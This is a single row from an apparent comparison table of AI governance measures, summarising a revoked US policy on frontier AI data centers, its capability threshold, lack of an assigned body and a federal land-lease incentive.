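| US: frontier AI data center (revoked) | Could develop a model that roughly matches the best | Yes, as models improve | Nobody assigned | Chance to lease federal land, with conditions |
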